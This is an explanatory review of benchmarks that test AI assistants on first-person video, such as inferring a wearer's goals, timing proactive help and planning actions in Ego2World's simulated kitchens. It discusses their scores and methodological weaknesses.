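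Some questions also have more than one good answer. When a trainee asks how to pierce the dough, the options include both making a superficial hole and creating a small indentation on the surface, but only one counts as correct. When another trainee asks what to do with the spinach after cooking it, the options include adding béchamel, adding parmesan and nutmeg, and finishing it with lemon and butter. All of these are reasonable, and the right one depends on which dish the expert had in mind.

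### WAGIBench: guessing what the wearer wants

A trainee's question gives the assistant a lot of information. WAGIBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), leaves out the question and tests whether a model can infer the wearer's request from what they have been doing.

The goals are things that smart glasses could do for someone, such as setting a timer or adding to a shopping list. About two-thirds are searches. In the tea example, the answer might be "set a timer for four minutes", not "make tea with milk". So the benchmark tests narrower goals than a planning question does, and the model never has to suggest a physical step.

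Veerabadran and colleagues wrote 165 short scripts so that they would know each participant's true goal. In one, the participant puts an object in a recycling bin while another item sits in front of them, and the goal is to find out whether that second item is recyclable. The team collected 3,477 recordings from 348 people. The scripted goals are more reliable than the ones GPT-4 inferred for EgoPlan-Bench, but the participants were acting.

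Models get three kinds of evidence besides the video:

- Speech, as a transcript.
- The contents of seven phone apps, including a calendar, messages and notes. A language model invented these to protect people's privacy.
- Descriptions of up to five earlier recordings of the same person, which may reveal a habit.

Every recording comes with all of these sources, but much of the material is irrelevant. The apps contain a useful clue for 856 recordings, and the history does for 535. Adding a relevant source raised multiple-choice scores by up to 35%. Irrelevant material made smaller models less accurate but had little effect on large ones.

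Veerabadran and colleagues compared people and models on 584 recordings that needed only video and sound and had close agreement among annotators. With four options and unrelated distractors, people scored 97% and the best model 91%. With more similar distractors, the scores fell to 93% and 84%.

Even the similar distractors are not very close to the correct goal. If the goal is to search for how to train a dog to sit, the wrong options include searching for how to look after a tree and how to memorize information. A model that notices the dog can rule out both without inferring much about what the wearer wants.

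Writing the goal is much harder than picking it. On the full set of recordings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 87.7% on multiple choice and 55.0% when it had to write the goal itself. Veerabadran and colleagues describe the second score as producing relevant goals 55% of the time, but it is an average that includes half credit for borderline answers. They didn't ask people to write goals, so the gap between people and models on this version is unknown. Two people watching someone hold styrofoam over a recycling bin might well write different goals.

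Trimming also reduced the recordings from 264 hours to 29 by removing poor recordings and everything outside the script. A model therefore gets about half a minute of video that contains the clue. An assistant on smart glasses would have to find that half-minute in hours of recording.

### Pause-and-Think: suggesting the next step in words

Pause-and-Think (Singh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests models' advice on physical tasks using free-form answers. It has 100 questions each from EPIC-KITCHENS, Ego4D and Assembly101, a collection of videos of people assembling toys. The clips mix first-person and third-person views, and the results don't separate the two. The published scores imply that about 90 of the 300 questions are about planning and the rest are about the scene.

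For a planning question, Singh and colleagues split a clip of at most 20 seconds in two and give the model only the first part. In one example, the user says they have just secured a wheel to the rear axle of a toy car and asks what to do next to continue assembling it. The user gives both the goal and the latest progress, so the model has less to work out than if the user only asked "Now what?"

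Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, wrote the questions and reference answers. It produced several candidates for each clip, and the program kept the most common answer if that answer agreed with the annotations and the video. For planning questions, the answer also had to fit what happened in the second part of the clip.

GPT-5.1 then marks each response as right or wrong, using the video and the reference answer. It may accept a plan that differs from the reference if the plan would achieve the goal with objects in view. In the toy car example, it accepted fitting the next wheel to the front axle and rejected aligning the chassis with the rear axle first. Whether the rejected order would have failed depends on how the toy fits together, so the judge needs to understand the task as well as the model being tested does.

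The table shows some of the scores, in percent. Singh and colleagues trained the small model on about 10,000 examples from the same pipeline, with written reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Scene | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.1 | 86.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.6 | 74.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 53.0 | 72.3 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 55.0 | 64.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 46.9 | 53.8 | 49.0 |

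The trained model's overall score fell to 23.7% without the video, so its answers do depend on the footage. Leaving the reasoning out of the model's training lowered its planning score from 64.8% to 52.2% but made almost no difference on scene questions.

The judge can accept several plans, while a factual answer has to match the reference, so GPT-5.2's high planning score doesn't show that planning is easier than describing the scene. Singh and colleagues suggest that the leading models do well on planning partly because they give broadly plausible answers. If so, some of the score comes from advice that would suit many moments in the task.

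The way Singh and colleagues chose the questions raises another doubt. They picked 210 of the 300 because GPT-5 had failed them, yet GPT-5 then scored 59.3%. If it had failed those 210 again, it could have scored at most 30%. They don't explain the discrepancy. They may have screened the questions under different conditions, or the answers and marking may vary a lot between runs.

Singh and colleagues give no human score for comparison. They decided against a formal study because advice is subjective, and had reviewers look at randomly selected questions instead.

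### Deciding when to interrupt

In these three tests, the model always answers at a moment that someone else has chosen. Several newer benchmarks, including *EgoPro-Bench* (2026) and EgoServe, test timing. In *Vinci2*, Gong, Yan and colleagues (2026) built EgoServe from 128 hours of first-person video with about 3,400 moments when help would be useful. Without being prompted, the model has to decide when to speak and which of ten kinds of help to offer, from safety warnings to advice about habits that show up over several days.

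An intervention counts as correct if it offers the right kind of help within a set time of one of those moments. The limit is 10 seconds for guided tasks, 25 for cooking and 60 for recordings of daily life. The main measure, F1, combines the share of the model's interventions that were correct with the share of the moments it caught. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gong and colleagues' own system scored 8.0 and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 4.7. Their system did better on next-step guidance, at 24.7.

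Those scores are very low, but they may understate how much of the advice was useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the moments from existing annotations and people checked them, but a useful remark at any other time counts as a false alarm. The comparison also has no human score, so we can't tell how often two sensible people would choose the same moments. Still, *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026), which used recordings of human instructors, also found that existing systems rarely spoke up at the right time with something meaningful.

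Scores are much higher when the task is simpler. In EgoProactive, a 2026 contest, the wearer starts by saying what they need help with, and the model then decides every eight seconds whether to speak. A model's score is the average of its F1 scores for speaking and for staying silent. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) describes the entry that won the division for larger models with 0.72 out of 1. On the contest's public videos, a model that never spoke scored 0.31 and one that always spoke scored 0.35. The contest doesn't score what the model says, so Umapathi trained the model only to decide whether to speak and used a template for the words.

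A program may get a good timing score without using the video. Bohe Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, tested a timer on Ego-MC-Bench, a cooking benchmark in which a model must confirm when each step is finished and point out mistakes. The timer flagged a mistake 25 seconds into every step and marked the step finished at 30 seconds. Its F1 for mistakes was 0.373 out of 1, while the best published result was 0.27.

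This timer didn't confirm any steps at the right time, so it would be useless in a kitchen. Other timing rules confirm more steps but catch fewer mistakes. Chen worked out the best combinations of confirmed steps and caught mistakes that a program could reach without the video, and none of the 18 published results did better. This is partly because the benchmark accepts a response up to 15 seconds early or late, so a well-chosen delay will often be close enough.

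Chen then trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording. The moments were the same amount of time into two different steps, but only one step was finished, so a timer couldn't distinguish them. On new pairs, the model ranked the finished step higher 90% to 92% of the time, compared with 66% before training. So models can learn from the video when to speak, but what they say can still be wrong. Chen checked 25 of the model's correctly timed mistake reports and found that in 13 the model described a different mistake from the one in the annotations.

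Gong and colleagues don't report how a timer would score on EgoServe. The model also has to choose the right kind of help, which makes lucky hits less likely, but the timing tolerance of up to 60 seconds makes them more likely. Since the best score is 8.0, a timer's score would be worth checking.

### What realism costs

EgoPlan-Bench could produce thousands of questions from existing footage, but coaching sessions need people to take part. Ego-EXTRA has only one expert for each type of work, so its correct answers for bakery tasks reflect one baker's methods. Pause-and-Think has so few planning questions that the trained model's score of 64.8% has a margin of error of about ten points.

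Conversation is also hard to turn into test questions. In one exchange that Ragusa and colleagues published, a trainee asks whether a mixture needs more breadcrumbs, and the expert says it needs a little. The trainee then asks whether to add more, and the expert says yes. The advice works because the expert can watch the mixture change and adjust the advice. Ego-EXTRA turns such exchanges into separate questions with one right answer each, so a model that gave a slightly wrong amount would have no chance to correct it.

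Veerabadran and colleagues tested the language model that judges WAGIBench's written goals by having it and human raters compare pairs of proposed goals for the same recording. The model agreed with people 76.8% of the time, and people agreed with each other 75.2% of the time, so by this measure the model is as good a judge as another person. But because people disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons, some of the uncertainty comes from the question itself, and a better judge wouldn't remove it.

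## Ego2World: carrying out the plan and checking the result

Finding out what a plan achieves requires carrying it out. A recording can't show what would have happened if the wearer had chosen differently, so EgoPlan-Bench can only check whether an answer matches what the wearer did. Causal-Plan-Bench uses a judge model to decide whether a repaired plan would work.

*Ego2World* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) converts annotated cooking videos into simulated kitchens. An agent, made up of a language model and some controlling software, works through a task one action at a time. The simulator accepts or rejects each action, updates the kitchen and checks the result at the end. The kitchens are symbolic, meaning they consist of facts, such as that a glass is empty and on the counter. The simulator does not model physics or produce new pictures.

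### From filmed kitchens to rules

The videos come from HD-EPIC, the home-kitchen recordings that Perrett and colleagues collected. For at least three days, participants wore camera glasses whenever they entered their kitchens. They then watched the recordings and described what they had done, often adding how and why. Annotators marked the start and end of 59,454 actions and tracked the objects that people moved. The team also built a 3D model of each kitchen, with an average of 46 labeled fixtures such as cupboards, drawers and appliances.

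HD-EPIC has its own test of 26,650 five-option questions, but they mostly test comprehension. Google's Gemini Pro scored 37.6%, and people scored 90.3% on a sample. For Ego2World, the annotations matter more than the questions, because they are detailed enough to reconstruct where things were and how they changed.

Cheng and colleagues made the conversion in five steps:

1. A language model groups neighboring narrations into short operations, such as opening a bottle, pouring from it and closing it.
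2. A hand-made table maps more than 300 classes of verbs to 155 action types.
3. The scene annotations supply the starting state, including where each object is and what it contains.
4. Rules specify what must be true before an action and what the action changes.
5. Each task gets a fixed set of conditions for success, which the researchers settled before testing any planner.

Cheng and colleagues gave examples of rules in an earlier version of the paper, from May 2026. Slicing a cucumber requires a whole cucumber and a knife in the hand, and it turns the cucumber into a sliced one. A coffee machine brews only if it contains a capsule and has a cup under it.

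### Add Squash, from narration to verdict

About nine seconds into one HD-EPIC video, the participant's narration reads, "Pour a small 1/20th measure of squash into the glass." Squash is a fruit concentrate diluted with water. The narrations just before and after describe unscrewing the cap and closing it. The conversion combines the three narrations into one operation and turns the middle one into a "pour" action, with squash as the substance and the glass as the destination.

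The only condition for the Add Squash task is that the glass contains squash at the end. The amount doesn't matter, so an agent that filled the glass with undiluted squash would succeed. The cap doesn't have to be back on either.

Cheng and colleagues describe two agents running Qwen-Plus, a language model from Alibaba. One agent kept its memory throughout the recording, picked up the squash and poured it into the glass. The other lost its memory after every operation. It tried three times to pick up the squash, but the simulator rejected each attempt. It then picked up the glass and never tried to pour.

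Both agents reached the end of all four operations, and the simulator accepted about 76% of the actions in each attempt, so only the check on the glass distinguishes the successful attempt from the failed one.

In the successful attempt, the simulator accepted the pour even though it had rejected attempts to open the bottle. In a coffee task, it accepted the pouring of milk even though it rejected four attempts to open the milk. The rule for pouring apparently doesn't check whether the container is open, so an agent can succeed in a way that would be impossible in a real kitchen.

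### What is true and what the agent believes

The simulator keeps a complete record of the kitchen, which the agent never sees in full. The agent keeps its own record of where it thinks things are, based on what it has observed and which actions worked. Cheng and colleagues call this second record the agent's belief. The simulator uses its complete record to decide whether an action is possible and whether a task has succeeded, so the agent can't succeed just by believing that a glass is full.

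A rejected action changes nothing in the kitchen, and the simulator reports which requirement the agent failed to meet. The state of the kitchen carries over from one task to the next within a recording, so if the agent leaves the milk on the counter after making coffee, the milk is still there when the next task starts.

The agent's beliefs can be vague or out of date. In one coffee task, the agent put a mug under the machine's nozzle, but a later observation replaced that location in its memory with the less precise "countertop."

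This separation lets Ego2World test situations that EgoPlan-Bench leaves out, such as fetching milk from a closed fridge. The agent may need an object it can't see, go to the wrong place and have to look elsewhere.

### Three ways to score an attempt

The strictest measure is success, which requires the agent to finish its run and meet every condition. The second measure gives partial credit:

share of conditions met = conditions that are true at the end / all conditions for the task

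A finished run that meets three of four conditions has a share of 0.75 but doesn't count as a success. A run that doesn't finish gets zero on both measures. "Finished" only means that the agent has no actions left to try. In one logged operation, the agent failed four times to switch on a milk frother, and the operation still counted as finished.

Partial credit can also reward the wrong result. Suppose a task requires a particular cup to be in the cupboard and the cupboard door to be closed. An agent that puts away the wrong cup and closes the door gets 0.5. If the door was closed from the start, an agent could get the same score by doing something irrelevant. Cheng and colleagues confirmed that no task begins with all its conditions met, but they don't report how much partial credit an agent would get without changing anything relevant to the task.

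The third measure, action validity, is the share of attempted actions that the simulator accepts. It shows whether the agent's actions were possible, but not whether they were useful.

### Six planners on 105 tasks

The main comparison has 105 tasks from four kitchens. For 34 of them, such as Add Squash, the success conditions describe the kitchen's final state. The other 71 are event tasks, in which the agent must perform certain actions on certain objects. Cheng and colleagues used event tasks where the simulated state wasn't detailed enough to define success. The table gives percentages, except for the number of finished runs.

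| Planner | Finished runs (of 105) | End-state tasks: success | End-state tasks: conditions met | Event tasks: conditions met | Actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 17.65 | 26.40 | 5.56 | 54.44 |
| Qwen-Plus | 44 | 17.65 | 23.53 | 2.46 | 57.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 14.71 | 24.25 | 5.56 | 59.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 14.71 | 21.94 | 3.92 | 56.91 |
| GLM-5 | 56 | 11.76 | 17.70 | 2.28 | 50.72 |
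| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65 | 8.82 | 22.37 | 6.27 | 52.77 |

The best planners completed six of the 34 end-state tasks (17.65%) and the worst completed three (8.82%), a difference of only three tasks. On the 71 event tasks, the planners met between 2.28% and 6.27% of the conditions, and the published totals imply that none of them fully completed more than one task.

Event tasks may be harder partly because they depend on the choice of verb. One condition accepts juicing, extracting, squeezing or pressing an orange half on a juicer, but an agent that chose "turn" for the same movement would get no credit. End-state tasks avoid this by accepting any sequence of actions that produces the right result. They do more to solve the problem of having only one recorded answer, but they make up less than a third of the set.

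Cheng and colleagues compared every pair of planners on conditions met, actions accepted and runs finished, and adjusted for the large number of comparisons. GPT-5.5 had clearly more accepted actions than GLM-5, and four pairs differed clearly in how many runs they finished. No two planners differed clearly in the share of conditions they met, so the results don't support ranking them by what they achieved.

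The scores also depend heavily on how success is defined. In the May version, the same six planners succeeded on 77% to 97% of tasks. Most of the drop by October probably comes from the stricter criterion, although the tasks also differed and the planners had completed different numbers of them in May. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest success rate in May, at 97%, but tied for the lowest in October, at 3.8% over all 105 tasks.

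Action validity needs similar caution. In the May version, Cheng and colleagues replayed the reference actions derived from the videos. The actions achieved every goal, but the simulator accepted only 58.9% of them. They don't report this figure for the October version. If it is still similar, the planners' rates of 51% to 59% are close to what a correct run would get, and a rejected action is weak evidence of a planning mistake.

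### What memory changes

To study memory, Cheng and colleagues ran Qwen-Plus twice on 51 end-state tasks from seven kitchens. In one run it kept its belief for a whole recording, and in the other it lost its belief after each operation, as in the two Add Squash attempts.

| | Memory kept | Memory reset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 6 of 51 | 6 of 51 | None |
| Actions accepted | 45.94% | 41.79% | +4.15 points |
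| Requests to look at an image | 95 | 976 | −90.27% |
| Text and image tokens processed | 27.14 million | 23.58 million | +15% |

The gain in accepted actions is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 7.78 points. The fall in image requests is much clearer, but it follows largely from the agent's design. The controlling software requests an image only when the agent needs an object that is neither visible nor in memory, so remembering more will almost automatically lead to fewer image requests. The fall therefore doesn't show that the model has learned when to look.

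Cheng and colleagues detected no gain in task completion from memory. Four tasks succeeded both with and without memory, two only with it, and two only without it. With so few successes, they can't rule out a real difference of about six points in either direction. In the October version, they dropped the May abstract's claim that memory improved task completion, which their paired tests in May hadn't supported with a significant effect.

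An agent can have a larger share of its actions accepted and still fail the task. Preparing mushrooms was one of the tasks that the agent completed only without memory. With memory, the agent had 85 of its 122 actions accepted by the simulator but got stuck in the last operation. Without memory, the simulator accepted only 26 of 46 actions, but the mushrooms ended up clean.

### How much planning is left for the model?

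Ego2World is built from first-person video, but the agent doesn't watch any. When it looks at part of the kitchen, it gets an old picture of that area and a text description of what has changed since the recording began. If the picture shows milk on the counter but the milk is gone according to the text, the text takes priority. Sometimes the software falls back on a stock picture of the same kind of area, possibly from a different recording.

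A separate model, Qwen-VL-Plus, interprets these pictures, and all six planners receive its findings as text instead of the images. They also get a text list of visible objects and up to 50 suggested actions within reach. In the memory study, the agent that kept its memory requested a picture only about once every 41 operations. The benchmark therefore tests very little of what makes first-person video difficult, such as motion blur, hidden objects and finding the relevant moment in a long recording.

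The agent also gets step instructions. In Add Squash, the instruction is to open the bottle, pour squash into the glass and close the bottle, so the planner doesn't have to work out that the next step is to pour. The planner still has to turn this into actions the simulator will accept, using the right objects, and recover when something fails. EgoPlan-Bench tests almost the opposite skill, because a model must choose the next step but never has to carry it out.

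The software also makes some of the remaining decisions. It can send the agent to an object's remembered location, and it suggests repairs when an action fails. About a fifth of the 322,748 attempted actions in the main comparison were such repairs, and they count toward the share of accepted actions. The scores therefore measure the whole system more than the language model.

The six models could probably do better. Cheng and colleagues either turned off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, or requested that it be off, for all of them. More reasoning can make a large difference to a score, as it did for GPT-5.4 on EgoGapBench. None of the six is among the strongest models available in late 2026 either, so the low success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

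The rules are also limited to cooking. According to the May version, a new combination of actions can fail because no rule covers it, even if it would work in a real kitchen. Extending Ego2World to bike repair, for example, would require new rules and similarly detailed annotations.

### Are the tasks solvable?

When every planner fails most tasks, the tasks may be flawed. Cheng and colleagues checked this by replaying operations from the original videos in the simulator. The replay met the conditions for all 105 tasks, and no task's conditions were already met at the start.

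Ego2World also tested the checker on 317 sets of deliberately inadequate evidence, such as the right action on the wrong object, and the checker rejected all of them. For ten tasks in which two steps could happen in either order, it accepted both orders. These checks make it unlikely that the low scores come from impossible conditions or from a checker that rejects correct results.

The replay results don't show that an agent with a limited view could succeed, because the replay used the complete state of the kitchen to identify objects and prepare actions. For eight tasks, the researchers also combined evidence from both sides of a task boundary. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the replay didn't run under the same rules as the planners. They report no results for people using the agent's interface, so it is unclear how many of the failures a person would avoid.

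### ENACT: knowing what an action will do

An agent that chooses its own actions needs some idea of their effects. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this knowledge separately, using images from a simulated robot's point of view. The robot does household activities in BEHAVIOR, a physics simulator with rendered scenes.

In one version of the task, the model sees the starting image and a list of actions in order, and must put the images of the results in order. In the other, it sees the images in order and must put the actions in order. There are 8,972 questions, with sequences of 3 to 10 steps. A program accepts any order that fits the evidence, not just the recorded one. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the whole order was correct.

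| | Sorting images, 3 steps | Sorting images, 10 steps | Sorting actions, 3 steps | Sorting actions, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6 | 5.0 | 86.2 | 13.0 |
| People | 90.4 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 85.0 |

GPT-5's decline is partly because longer sequences are harder to get right by chance. The starting image counts as a step, so a three-step question has only two images to sort, and random guessing would get about half of these questions right. A ten-step question has nine images, which can go in 362,880 orders. But people barely do worse on the longer sequences. The same gap appears with partial credit for correct steps, where GPT-5 falls from 84.6% to 46.9% on sorting images while people stay at about 95%.

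This suggests GPT-5 had trouble following a long chain of consequences. Wang and colleagues found that most of its errors were changes it had missed or imagined. The results are from 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

ENACT still doesn't let a model choose an action and see the result, because the question already includes the actions. *EXPLORE-Bench* (2026) describes a related test based on real first-person videos, in which a model gets a long list of actions and must predict the resulting scene.

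### Realistic pictures or real consequences

Test designers can keep real footage and give up consequences, or allow consequences and replace the footage with something else.

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) partly gets around this by having agents change a database, so the video never has to change. The agents watch first-person clips of 10 to 30 seconds, talk to a simulated user and use software tools. One instruction is to check the price of a wine in the video and, if it costs more than $100, add the cheapest sweet wine of the same origin to the user's cart. The best model got both the required tool calls and the final database right in an average of 34.95% of tasks. This approach works well for shopping, but not for physical actions such as pouring water into a cup.

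| Benchmark | What the model gets | What its answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| EgoPlan-Bench | Real first-person video of the task so far | Nothing |
| EgoBench | A short real first-person clip | A database |
| ENACT | Images from a simulated robot's view | Nothing |
| Ego2World | Text, partly based on old real images | The state of a symbolic kitchen |

Generated video could in theory provide both realistic pictures and the consequences of an agent's actions. But according to *Ego2Act* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, even the best generators struggle to show a first-person task done correctly from start to finish. An agent tested in generated video might therefore fail because the generator made a mistake.

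Rendered scenes may be a better option for now than replacing the camera view with text. Wang and colleagues gave one open model 960 similar questions about real videos, and it did about as well as on the simulated ones. Changing how realistic the simulated images looked also made no significant difference to GPT-5 mini's performance. These tests used selected frames in which the changes were usually visible, so they don't show how models would perform with the blur and sudden turns of a head camera.

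In the May version, Cheng and colleagues suggested connecting their rules to a photorealistic display. HD-EPIC's 3D kitchens would be a natural starting point because they already include cupboards, counters and appliances. Someone would still have to model the things people handle, such as the squash bottle, and show how they look when open, half empty or spilled.
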